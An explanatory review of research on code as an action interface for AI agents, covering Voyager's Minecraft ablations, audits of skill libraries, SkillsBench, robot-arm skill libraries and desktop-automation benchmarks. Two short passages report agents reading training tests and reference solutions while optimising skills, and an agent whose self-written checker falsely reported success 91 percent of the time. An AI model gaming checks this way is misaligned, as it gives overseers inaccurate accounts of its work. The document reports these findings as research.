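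None of these coding studies included an agent that could search, read and edit files but not run anything, including the project's own tests, so they don't measure how much code execution itself contributes. Other fields, such as robot control, do have comparisons in which one side lacks code. The nearest coding result is a test cited by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo received the files that seemed most relevant and had to write its repair in a single reply. It solved 2.7 percent of the 300 tasks, compared with 11.0 percent when it had a shell and a worked example. But the shell also let it look for other files and take more than one turn, so running code may account for only part of the difference.

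The equal pass rates tell us more about whether one code interface can replace a longer list of tools. Claude Code and Codex come with tools designed for reading and changing software. When Yang, Yu and Desell replaced all of these with a single tool for running code, both agents completed about as many tasks as before, and in two of the four comparisons they cost a fifth to a quarter less to run.

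## Voyager and what its ablations show

The coding agents in those tests worked on one task at a time. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead let their Minecraft agent choose its own tasks and build new programs from ones it had saved. Voyager found far more items than the other agents they tested, but most of the experiments changed parts of the system other than its code interface.

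Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials in a world made of blocks and craft them into tools, and each better tool lets them mine harder materials. The usual order of tools is wood, stone, iron and diamond.

### How Voyager learns a skill

Voyager uses GPT-4 in three roles. The first is to propose a task based on a description of the agent's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures. The second is to write a JavaScript function for the task. The harness runs the function in the game and adds any error messages and game messages to the prompt. The third role is to judge from the agent's new state whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, suggest what to change. After four failed programs, the agent moves on to another task.

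Examples in Voyager's prompts show how a skill is created and saved. Suppose GPT-4 proposes crafting a wooden pickaxe. The agent has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks, but the first program fails to produce a pickaxe. GPT-4, acting as the checker, reports the failure and recommends crafting the pickaxe at the table with three planks and two sticks. GPT-4 then revises the program, the agent gets its pickaxe, and the harness saves the function as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

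To make the function easy to find again, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If the next task is to mine cobblestone, GPT-3.5 first suggests a general approach. The harness compares that suggestion and the latest game messages with the saved descriptions, and copies the five closest programs into the prompt. GPT-4 might then write this, in shortened form:

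```javascript
async function mineCobblestone(bot) {
  if (!hasItem(bot, "wooden_pickaxe")) {
    await craftWoodenPickaxe(bot);
  }
  await equipItem(bot, "wooden_pickaxe");
  const found = await exploreUntil(bot, direction, 60, () => findStone(bot));
  if (found) await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 8);
}
```

The new program calls the saved skill if the agent has no pickaxe. If the program works, the harness saves it too, and later programs can get cobblestone without referring to the pickaxe. In a check of 309 searches, the right skill was among the five closest matches in 96.5 percent and ranked first in 80.2 percent.

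The saved programs are often less general than this suggests. The prompt asks for reusable functions, but the published examples include `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`, `catchFiveFishSafely` and `smeltFiveRawIron`. The last one makes a furnace if necessary but assumes the agent already has the iron and coal. If a later task needs eight iron ingots, GPT-4 has to adapt the code instead of calling it.

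### Results from three trials

Wang, Xie and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for building agents, which they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures, and AutoGPT breaks a large goal into smaller ones. Each agent had three trials of 160 rounds. Counting the published lists gives these numbers of different items:

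| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 | 19.3 |
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 | 62.7 |

The paper rounds Voyager's average to 63 items and reports it as 3.3 times that of the other agents, but that ratio compares Voyager only with AutoGPT, the best of them. Three trials is a small sample, but Voyager's worst trial produced more than twice as many items as any other agent's best, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

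Voyager also made better tools sooner. The next table shows the average number of rounds each agent, including a version of Voyager without its skill library, took to make each kind of tool. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one trial of three) |

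The paper reports that AutoGPT obtained iron tools in all three trials, but the item list for its first trial contains no tools. The two sets of results may come from different runs.

Other researchers have roughly reproduced Voyager's early progress. Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, ran Voyager with GPT-4 Turbo, and it reached wooden, stone and iron tools after an average of 8, 10 and 27 rounds. Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, used the newer GPT-4o and saw slower progress, at 11, 19 and 25 rounds, and one of the three runs failed to reach iron within the 30-round limit. They suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 better.

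### The other agents wrote code too

According to the paper's appendix, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT also acted by writing programs, and could revise each one up to three times. Voyager's lead over them therefore can't come from the choice of code over structured calls.

Reflexion is the most useful comparison because it received the same game messages, error messages and descriptions of the agent's state as Voyager, used the same method of checking for success, and lacked only the task proposals and the skill library. It was told only to explore the world and get as many items as possible, and it found five. A code interface and a capable model were not enough without suitable tasks.

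### Tasks, checks and the model that writes the code

The ablations support the same conclusion. Wang, Xie and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time and counted the items it found. The last column gives their figures as item counts, assuming that the full version finds 63.

| Change | Reported effect | Approximate items |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks chosen at random | 93% fewer items | 4 |
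| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | GPT-4 finds 5.7 times as many | 11 |
| No check for success | 73% fewer items | 17 |

The random tasks came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained. An agent with no wood might have to make a diamond sword, run out of attempts, and then receive another impossible task. The agent had the same interface and knowledge of programming as before, but it found about as few items as Reflexion.

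This shows that the order of tasks matters, but not that GPT-4 is especially good at choosing it. In another version, the agent followed ten tasks that people had written, leading from mining wood to mining a diamond. It found fewer items than the full version, but the list covered only what a player needs for a diamond, so it was a poor guide for an agent trying to find as many different items as possible.

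Removing the success check hurt performance partly because the agent then spent four rounds on every task, even if its first program had worked. It could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 rounds, while the full version could move on as soon as it succeeded. The agent also did worse without error messages or without game messages, which supports the view that running programs helps by showing the model its mistakes. However, removing either did less damage than removing the check.

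Of these experiments, the one that replaces GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing programs comes closest to testing programming knowledge. GPT-4 still proposed the tasks and checked the results, so the drop in performance must come from the program-writing step. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-4's better coding. But that step also requires the model to explain the last failure and plan what the agent should do next, and GPT-3.5 may have been worse at those too.

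In *MindForge*, Lică, Colle and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at why weaker models fail. They ran Voyager with small open-weight models and gave it four attempts to collect one block of dirt or wood. GPT-4 always succeeded. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 27 percent of the time on each task, and Mistral 7B succeeded 7 percent of the time with dirt and 4 percent with wood. Some failures came from faulty code and others from false beliefs about the game, such as the idea that digging dirt requires a tool.

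Lică and colleagues then changed the agent to keep track of its beliefs and past failures, which raised Mistral's success rate with dirt to 37.5 percent. The rate reached 83 percent when a human expert could also advise the agent through the game's chat. With enough help, the model could evidently write a working program for this task. But the experiments don't show whether its earlier failures came from faulty code or faulty beliefs, because an adviser can correct both.

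### What the skill library added

Without its library, Voyager took 29 rounds instead of 21 to reach iron tools. The results varied by about 11 and 7 rounds respectively, so with three trials each, the difference could be due to chance. The version without the library reached stone tools slightly sooner. It never made a diamond tool, but the full version did so only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the version without the library tended to stop finding new items in later rounds, when tasks build more on earlier ones.

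The agents then started in a new world with no belongings and were given four tasks they had not attempted before. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with at most 50 rounds per attempt. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts and, where some failed, the number of successes.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
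| AutoGPT | none | none | none | none |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | none | 30 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager without library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library saved about a third of the rounds but made little difference to which tasks Voyager could complete. This fits the knowledge view, which predicts that GPT-4 can write the programs again. AutoGPT went from no successes to four with the same library, which better fits the view that working programs themselves are valuable. Later studies of skill libraries test this on other kinds of task.

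Without its library, Voyager made no diamond tools in 160 rounds of free exploration. Still without the library, but asked specifically for a diamond pickaxe, it succeeded in two of three attempts, after 36 rounds on average. The missing library therefore can't have been the only obstacle during exploration, and the lack of an explicit diamond goal seems to have mattered too. Similarly, when Yu and Lu added their test goals to Voyager's task list, the average time to obtain a diamond fell from 113 rounds to 75.

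### The functions people wrote

Voyager's programs are short partly because people had already written the difficult parts. Wang, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 eight primitive functions for exploring, mining, crafting, placing, smelting, fighting, and moving items into and out of chests. They built these on Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that controls a Minecraft character and finds paths through the world.

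`killMob(bot, "pig")`, for example, finds a pig, attacks it and collects what it drops. `smeltItem(bot, "raw_iron", "coal", 5)` repeats the smelting five times, each time adding fuel and metal, waiting 12 seconds and taking out the ingot. A person wrote the loop inside this function, and an agent could call the function just as well in JSON. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to use the primitives for jobs such as mining and crafting instead of Mineflayer's lower-level functions.

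GPT-4's own code still adds logic that checks the agent's inventory, chooses among types of wood, calls saved skills and tries again when fishing fails. `exploreUntil` also takes a small function as an argument, which lets GPT-4 specify exactly when to stop exploring. A structured tool could not accept an arbitrary stopping rule unless one of its fields allowed code.

The harness also helps by letting the agent keep its belongings when it dies and by giving it the names of nearby blocks, its coordinates and the type of terrain. Human players would have to work out this information from the screen. When Yu and Lu withheld it, Voyager failed all nine attempts at three tasks such as finding a river, compared with three successes in nine attempts when it had the information.

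Voyager's lack of image input also limits its tasks. The original prompt told GPT-4 to avoid building tasks, because the checker could not see the result. Smyth and Suglia gave the model screenshots and rewrote the prompts to encourage building. In tests of five structures, including walls and staircases, the agent succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts. The checker also accepted two failed attempts at a pyramid.

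### What GPT-4 already knew about Minecraft

GPT-4 had also learned a good deal about Minecraft in training. *Lomekwi* (2026) gives the example of rotten flesh, which players usually get by killing zombies. A new player has to discover this, but GPT-4 had already learned it. Voyager could look things up in a Minecraft wiki, but Wang, Xie and colleagues call this optional, since even GPT-3.5 understood the game well. The game's messages also help. If the agent can't make an iron chestplate, the message states how many more iron ingots it needs.

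Yu and Lu tested how much this knowledge matters by changing the recipes. They kept the programming language, primitives and model the same, but much of what GPT-4 Turbo had learned about crafting was wrong under the new recipes. The table gives the average number of rounds over three trials, each limited to 200 rounds, and the number of successes where some trials failed.

| Goal | Normal recipes | Changed recipes |
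|---|---|---|
| Wooden tools | 8 | 95 (2 of 3) |
| Stone tools | 10 | 152 (2 of 3) |
| Iron tools | 27 | never |
| Diamond | 113 (2 of 3) | never |

With the changed recipes, Voyager took about 12 times as long to reach wooden tools and never reached iron. Much of its normal speed must therefore come from knowing the game, not from the interface or from knowing how to program. The test probably exaggerates the effect, though, because Yu and Lu left the original error messages in place. Voyager could receive instructions for recipes that no longer worked, which wouldn't happen in a truly unfamiliar game.

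### Minecraft without programs

Neither the ablations nor the main comparison replaced Voyager's code with structured calls. Two other Minecraft agents used fixed actions and did well. One of them, Yu and Lu's ADAM, chose from 41 actions, such as gathering iron ore, and six basic movements. It obtained a diamond in all three trials with normal recipes, after 68 steps on average, and in two of three with changed recipes. But it first learned what each action does through experiments in which it could choose its starting items, so the difference between its results and Voyager's doesn't measure the effect of giving up code.

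The other agent, from *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), appeared in the same month as Voyager. Its language model chose from nine kinds of structured action, such as exploring for an object, mining it or crafting something from it, and handwritten scripts carried out each action. The agent obtained all 262 items in the test at least once, and it got a diamond in 67.5 percent of 40 ten-minute games.

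These numbers aren't comparable with Voyager's 63 items, because Zhu and colleagues set each item as a separate goal and supplied the recipes and pages from a Minecraft wiki, while Voyager chose its own tasks within a single run. Still, an agent with fixed actions obtained a much wider range of items than Voyager found while exploring.

"Ghost in the Minecraft" shows in an ablation that an agent can benefit from past work without saving programs. After each success, the agent stored its list of actions, and the model later combined several lists into a plan for similar goals. The agent obtained diamonds in 35 percent of games without this memory and 67.5 percent with it. Before memory was added, supplying outside knowledge about the game had raised the success rate from 5 to 35 percent.

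Researchers still use programs as actions in Minecraft, the only one of the 12 games in the *Orak* benchmark (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) in which the model acts by writing code. *Orak*'s ablations vary the visual input, the agent's strategy and its training, but not the form of its actions. A direct test of the action format would give one model Voyager's primitives as structured tools, keep the same task proposals and success checks, and let the model save lists of calls instead of programs. The test would also have to replace the custom stopping rules in `exploreUntil` with a fixed set of choices, and the effect of that change would be evidence about what code adds.

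## Whether agents gain from the skills they save

Voyager's library saved the agent some rounds but made little difference to which tasks it could finish. Designers of skill libraries usually hope that the agent will also gain abilities over time without the model being retrained, because new programs can build on saved ones.

Sceptics point out that agents with a skill library often also get more attempts or more computing time, which can raise scores even if nothing carries over between tasks. A model that wrote a skill once can perhaps write it again when needed, so saving it may add only convenience.

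### One lemma in 20,000

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether two mathematics systems used what they had saved. One, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs in Isabelle, a language that lets a computer check every step. One part of the system attempts competition problems while another proves smaller results, called lemmas, and adds them to a library. For each attempt, the system retrieves lemmas that look relevant and puts them in the model's prompt.

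Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover's published logs of solved problems and counted a lemma as reused if it appeared in the solutions to at least two problems. LEGO-Prover had saved more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were in the prompt when the model solved a problem. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Because the model might have reworded a lemma, the researchers also searched for lemma names and found only six that appeared in two solutions.

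The other system, TroVE, saves Python functions. For each problem, the model writes five programs from scratch, five that create a new function and five that import a saved one, and the system picks the most common answer. After 3,201 test questions, TroVE's libraries contained 15 functions. The model reused two of them in correct solutions, a test for prime numbers that helped with two further questions and a test for perfect squares that helped with one. Both take a few lines of Python, and most models could write them from memory.

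Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then made reuse impossible. When each problem in a sample of 12 had its own library, LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer. When TroVE could no longer import saved functions but still wrote 15 programs, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, for example from 25.8 to 29.0 percent in number theory. They think TroVE had gained from voting among many answers, and LEGO-Prover from retrying lemmas it had failed to prove.

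These tests gave saved skills little chance to help. A sample of 12 problems offers few opportunities to reuse a skill, and the researchers suspect that the questions TroVE answered have little in common beyond what standard Python libraries already cover.

### Equal attempts and equal cost

LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that a lemma can help as an example even if the model doesn't copy it. In a follow-up, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, measured how far each lemma was from appearing in a solution:

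distance = (words deleted + words replaced) / words in the lemma

The numerator is the smallest number of changes needed for the lemma to appear in the solution in the right order, with any amount of other text in between. A ten-word lemma that appears with two words changed has a distance of 0.2.

The lemmas in the prompt resembled the solutions more closely than other lemmas from the same library did, so the model drew on them. But they were no more likely than the others to resemble the solutions to two different problems. They seem to have been too specific to help more than once.

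LEGO-Prover had still beaten a simpler method that turns an ordinary written proof directly into Isabelle. But Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, or 14 times with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved when both had the same number of attempts, and when LEGO-Prover was limited to the simpler method's budget.

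| Model | Share of test problems used | Simple method | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

A small budget might not give a library time to grow, so the researchers also gave the simple method LEGO-Prover's full budget. With both GPT models, it matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout. The researchers could not afford the same test with o3-mini.

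The audits cover only mathematics, and only models from 2023 to early 2025. Their distance measure detects copied text but not borrowed ideas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that models are bad at writing general results and would do better with libraries written by people.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Many agents can now load skills in a common format, a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates and reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such skills help on 87 tasks, ranging from office work to cybersecurity. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

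For three of these combinations, the researchers also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself. In the first session, the agent wrote skills for the task with the help of Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. In the second, it attempted the task with only the skills it had written.

| Model and harness | No skills (%) | Change with human-written skills (points) | Change with self-written skills (points) |
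|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The losses appear from the logs to have several causes. Sometimes the agent never found its skills in the second session, and sometimes it found them and followed incorrect instructions in them. At other times, it wrote skills instead of working on the task. The losses therefore reflect the two-session procedure as well as the quality of the skills.

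The agent also had little new to write down. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill written this way comes from what the model learned in training, with no feedback from trying the task. People could supply knowledge the model lacked. The skills they wrote helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), where models have had more relevant training. On one task that involved replaying a language model's cache, they raised the pass rate from 1.9 to 94.4 percent.

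Li and colleagues found that the most useful skills contained scripts with well-chosen settings and details such as the exact file format that the tests check. Compact skills added 19.0 points, while exhaustive documentation added 0.7. The average gain probably overstates how much a skill would help on an arbitrary task, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

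### Skills written after practice

Agents do better when they can try a task before writing the skill. In Zhang and colleagues' method, four agents attempt a training version of the task, each with a different strategy. Another agent compares the successes with the failures and writes a skill. Fresh agents then use the skill, and their mistakes guide a revision. A separate agent checks that the skill doesn't contain answers copied from the training task. On new versions of 83 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.9 percent without skills, 43.6 percent with human-written skills and 56.8 percent with skills learned this way.

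In *Skill∞* (October 2026), Tao, Wu and colleagues describe an agent that also improves its own instructions for improving skills, which are themselves stored as a skill. They tested it on the same 83 tasks with a different model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Skills | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Written by the agent before trying the task | 42.9 |
| Learned with the method of Zhang and colleagues | 54.5 |
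| Written by people | 56.4 |
| Learned with the new method, improvement instructions fixed | 55.9 |
| Learned with the full new method | 60.7 |

The comparison with people isn't quite fair. When the agent optimises a skill, it may read the tests and reference solutions for the training version of the task. SkillsBench required people to write their skills independently of its tasks, and rejected skills that gave away a solution.

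In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a three-dimensional scene. Its first skill contained only general advice, and every test attempt failed. The agent then read the program that had produced the correct training output and found the rule for assigning each part to a group. It added the rule to the skill, along with a script to apply it, and all five test attempts then passed. The skill did store something the model had failed to work out, but the agent had found it in a worked answer to a very similar task.

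Human-written skills still worked better than optimised ones on some tasks. Tao and colleagues report that on tasks the agent never solved unaided but passed at least 40 percent of the time with human-written skills, its pass rate with the optimised skills was 29.2 percent. On the 19 tasks that the agent could not solve either unaided or with human-written skills, its pass rate with the optimised skills was 30.5 percent.

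In these studies, each skill serves one kind of task, so they say little about whether a library becomes more useful as it grows.

### Robots that carry a library from task to task

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that control robots gain from the skills they save. In the main experiments, an agent writes a Python program that controls a simulated robot arm, runs it, looks at what went wrong and revises it. The program can call tools that find objects in camera images and move the arm. When time runs out, the harness freezes the program, which then has to work without the model. The agent saves useful code and written notes from its best program in a library that it takes to the next task.

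The 330 simulated tasks fall into five families. The agent starts with simple tasks, such as lifting a cube, and moves on to household tasks and altered versions of them. It then faces either LIBERO-RIG or RoboLab. In LIBERO-RIG, the robot has a hidden fault, such as a moved camera or worn gripper pads. RoboLab has 105 tasks in cluttered scenes in a different simulator. The agent has one hour for each task, or two for each RoboLab task.

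Scores can rise for reasons other than learning, and Wang and colleagues added a control for each one they identified.

| Other reason for a higher score | Control |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Runs without a library, and three short sessions that share the time of one long session |
| Familiar situations | Tests from starting positions the agent has never seen, and on changed or new tasks |
| Inside information | A separate program that grades the result with data the agent can't reach |
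| Luck | Repeated runs, usually three, each with its own library |
| More time | The same working time for each task in every comparison |

The experiment did not fully control for inside information. Agents often read the exact shape of objects from the simulator's files, which a real robot couldn't do.

The three short sessions start afresh, and the harness keeps the program that does best in validation tests. This is a fair version of simply trying again. The advantage of an agent with a library over these restarts then has two parts:

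library − restarts = (no library − restarts) + (library − no library)

"Library" and "no library" are the scores after one full session. The first bracket is the agent's gain from one long session instead of three short ones, and the second is its gain from the library. The equation is true by definition, but it prevents a common mistake, as these scores show.

| Model and tasks | Restarts (%) | No library (%) | Library (%) | Gain from long session (points) | Gain from library (points) |
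|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, LIBERO-RIG | 30.6 | 96.7 | 97.0 | +66.1 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, RoboLab | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 | +4.8 | +6.1 |
| Kimi K3, RoboLab | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 | +23.7 | +21.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, RoboLab | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 | −1.6 | −4.5 |

On LIBERO-RIG, Opus scored 66.4 points higher with a skill library than with restarts, but almost none of the difference came from the library. Restarting hurt Opus because each short session ended after 20 minutes, and Opus typically needed 28 to reach its first success. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6-Sol usually had its first success after 21 minutes, well within a 40-minute short session, so it lost nothing by restarting.

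### Where the library helped

Wang and colleagues examined 25 comparisons between agents with and without a library of saved skills, covering five models in five families of tasks. The library added an average of 12.0 points where the model succeeded 30 to 80 percent of the time without it, 3.0 points where the model succeeded less often, and 0.9 points where it succeeded more often.

Models in the top group nearly always succeeded, so they had little room to improve, but the library also removed a smaller share of their remaining failures, only a tenth compared with about a third in the middle group. Weak models saved few useful skills and rarely used the ones they had. One small model, Inkling-small, did so badly that the researchers withdrew it. After 47 tasks, its three libraries contained zero, six and two skills.

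The average for the middle group comes from 15 comparisons, but it falls to 9.5 points without one extreme result, Gemini 3.6 Flash's gain of 46.6 points on LIBERO-RIG. The figure for weak models comes from only two comparisons, both in RoboLab, so it could easily change with more data.

Repeated runs show that much of the apparent learning is luck. In 276 cases, a model had failed a task completely in two runs without a library. A run with a library had at least some success in 32.5 percent of these cases, but so did a third run without a library in 22.5 percent. About two thirds of the successes with a library would therefore probably have happened on another attempt without one, and the library accounts for the other ten percentage points.

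More attempts could also raise scores more than a library did. When Wang and colleagues ran three full-length RoboLab sessions without a library and kept the program that did best in validation tests, scores were 15 points higher than with one session, compared with an average RoboLab gain of 5.9 points from the library. But three sessions take three times as long, whereas an agent that has to do all the tasks anyway can build a library as it goes.

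### What the agents saved and reused

Unlike LEGO-Prover, some of the robot agents often reused the skills they saved. In the first half of RoboLab, Opus's programs imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times. About half of its RoboLab programs used skills it had written in the earlier simulator. One of these, which picks up a bowl too wide for the gripper by pinching its rim, appeared in 66 later programs.

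Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Competition problems often need different lemmas, but nearly every robot task involves grasping something, and no standard Python library contains a reliable way for this arm to hold a bowl. Even so, most skills went unused. Opus saved more than 300 in each full run, but a typical program imported five.

Kimi K3 provides the best evidence that a library can become more useful as it grows. During its first seven RoboLab tasks, it scored 26 points lower with its library than without it. From the 28th task onward, it scored 24 to 35 points higher with the library. By then, it had collected many routines for controlling the gripper and aligning it with objects. In one task, the robot had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without the library, the gripper came down on top of the banana, and all ten tests failed. With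 the library, Kimi's program used a skill saved from an earlier banana task to find the banana's long axis and grip across it, and all ten tests succeeded.

Skill libraries also preserve mistakes. In a separate experiment, agents practised without instructions or a judge and had to decide whether they had succeeded. One Opus run wrote a checking program after 16 attempts and saved a note that it worked. The checker then reported success 699 times, and 91 percent of those reports were wrong. Because the agent stopped trying whenever the checker reported success, it rarely attempted a second grasp. The run scored 4.6 percent, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

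### Borrowed libraries

GPT-5.6-Sol did worse in RoboLab with its own library than without one. To find out whether the model or the library caused this, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol libraries written by other models. For each task, it received the library as it stood before the other model had attempted that task, so it couldn't copy the other model's solution.

| Library given to GPT-5.6-Sol | RoboLab tests passed (%) |
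|---|---|
| None | 46.9 |
| Its own | 42.4 |
| Kimi K3's | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 5's | 60.6 |

GPT-5.6-Sol could evidently use a library well, but its own library contained mostly recipes for locating particular objects and few checks on whether a grasp had worked. When settings from an earlier task failed in a new scene, the model tended to keep adjusting them instead of trying something else.

Kimi's library raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by 8.8 points, even though Kimi passed only 30.1 percent of the tests without a library, far fewer than GPT-5.6-Sol. A weaker model's library can therefore help a stronger model, because it holds the results of practice that the stronger model hasn't had. The researchers used only one library from each model, so another from the same model might have helped more or less.

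### Code as a store of knowledge

In the borrowed-library experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol had the same training, tools and time per task in every condition, so the extra 13.7 points with Opus's library must come from what Opus had saved, apart from some variation between runs. Models can learn a lot about Python in training, but they can't learn how a particular gripper behaves in a particular simulator unless someone has written it down. An agent can find this out by experiment and save the answer in a program that another model can use.

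It's harder to say whether GPT-5.6-Sol could have found the same routines itself. For some models, a library mainly saves time. On LIBERO-RIG, Opus scored 96 percent in validation tests after half an hour with its library and 75 percent without it, but the scores were almost equal by the end of the hour. In RoboLab, a longer session probably wouldn't have closed the gap for GPT-5.6-Sol, though several new sessions might have. It had its first success within 40 minutes in 31 percent of its sessions, but almost never had its first success after 100 minutes.

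The experiment also doesn't show that the knowledge has to be stored as code, since the libraries contained written notes as well. On the altered household tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 18 points from its library but imported saved code in only about a third of its programs, so it seems to have read the library for ideas and facts. In the tests with Brainfuck, by contrast, a library of working code helped two models far more than written advice did. Which form helps more may depend on whether the model can write a working program from a description.

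None of this directly favours code over structured calls, because the robot agents wrote programs with or without a library. An agent limited to structured calls can also save its work, as the Minecraft agent did when it stored lists of successful actions. But a saved program can measure a new object and adjust the robot's movements, while a fixed list of actions can only repeat the same movements.

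## How far a code interface reaches

An interface is general if an agent can use it to write any program. An environment is programmable only if it also has connections through which a program can observe and change it, and people have usually built those in advance. For example, a robot's program can measure a new object only because someone has connected a camera to the robot's computer and written functions that read it. Whether code is a universal action interface depends on both the programs an agent can write and the connections available to them.

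### Computing anything with a model and a memory

An external memory and a short program can be enough to let a language model carry out any computation. A model that reads prompts only up to a fixed length and always gives the same reply to the same prompt is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Schuurmans (2023) removed this limit in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM model to a memory that stores values under names. In each cycle, a short program takes a prompt from the memory, fills in stored values, sends it to the model and saves the values assigned in the reply. One of those values determines the next prompt.

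Schuurmans used this system to simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can imitate any other. The machine reads one symbol at a time from a tape and follows a rule of this form:

f(state, symbol read) = (symbol to write, direction to move, next state)

The machine has 15 states and two symbols, so the rule covers only 30 cases, one of which stops the machine. For example, if the machine reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 0, moves right and switches to state B. The model got every case right, so the combined system can run any algorithm if it has enough memory and time. Schuurmans didn't retrain the model, and restricted the surrounding program to simple text matching and counting so that the program couldn't do the computing itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a model with no added memory, as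 long as its output can grow without limit.

Neither system can read a file or send an email until someone connects it to a disk or a mail server. An agent that writes Python needs the same kind of connection, and the hard cases for code differ mainly in which connection they need.

| Hard case | Can code reach it? | Through what? | Who built the connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with only a graphical interface | Usually | Simulated mouse and keyboard, accessibility data or saved files | Developers of applications, operating systems and automation tools |
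| Tasks that need sight | Partly | Cameras or screenshots, and models that find objects in images | Engineers and vision researchers |
| Tasks that need quick reactions | Yes, if a program can run without waiting for the model | Sensors and controllers | Engineers, though the agent can write the program |
| Systems that require permission | Only with access | An account, password or server | Whoever controls the system |
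| Physical work | Partly | Motors, sensors and motion software | Robotics engineers |

### Desktop software

OSWorld is a standard test of how well agents use a computer. Most of its tasks are short jobs on a Linux desktop, in programs such as Chrome and the office suite LibreOffice. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that about 15 percent of the 361 tasks it reviewed need only a terminal. In a further 30 percent, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. One such task is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can do the rest. The estimates are rough because one person classified all the tasks and another checked a sample.

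Code can reach the remaining tasks too, because OSWorld agents move the mouse by writing Python commands for the pyautogui library. But the agent then has to read the screen and choose the right place to click, which is a different skill from writing a script.

In *CoAct-1*, Song, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the two approaches separately and together. In their system, one model plans the work and hands each part either to a model that writes Python and bash or to one that clicks and types. The table shows the percentage of OSWorld tasks solved.

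| Type of task | Code only | Clicking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 40.9 | 43.5 | 64.8 |
| Browser, email and video player | 16.2 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Image and code editors | 53.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Operating system | 62.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| Several applications | 29.6 | 35.7 | 47.9 |
| All tasks | 35.7 | 50.7 | 60.8 |

Adding code helped most with office programs, whose documents a script can edit directly. Code alone did worst with the browser, email and video player. Part of the gap between clicking and writing code may be due to the models used, since only the one that clicked had special training in using computers.

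### Commands that developers left out

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the effect of the interface from that of the environment. They set 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Some agents could only click and type. Others could only use commands that developers had written for each application, and couldn't edit files directly or write their own programs to change the results.

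The best clicking agent passed 59.1 percent of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2 percent. The commands covered only 37.6 percent of the checkpoints used in grading. When the researchers added missing commands, the command-line score rose to 69.3 percent, but this is an upper estimate because they used the grading checks to decide what to add. Still, a missing or faulty command was the main cause of failure in 75 of the 80 failed command-line runs they examined.

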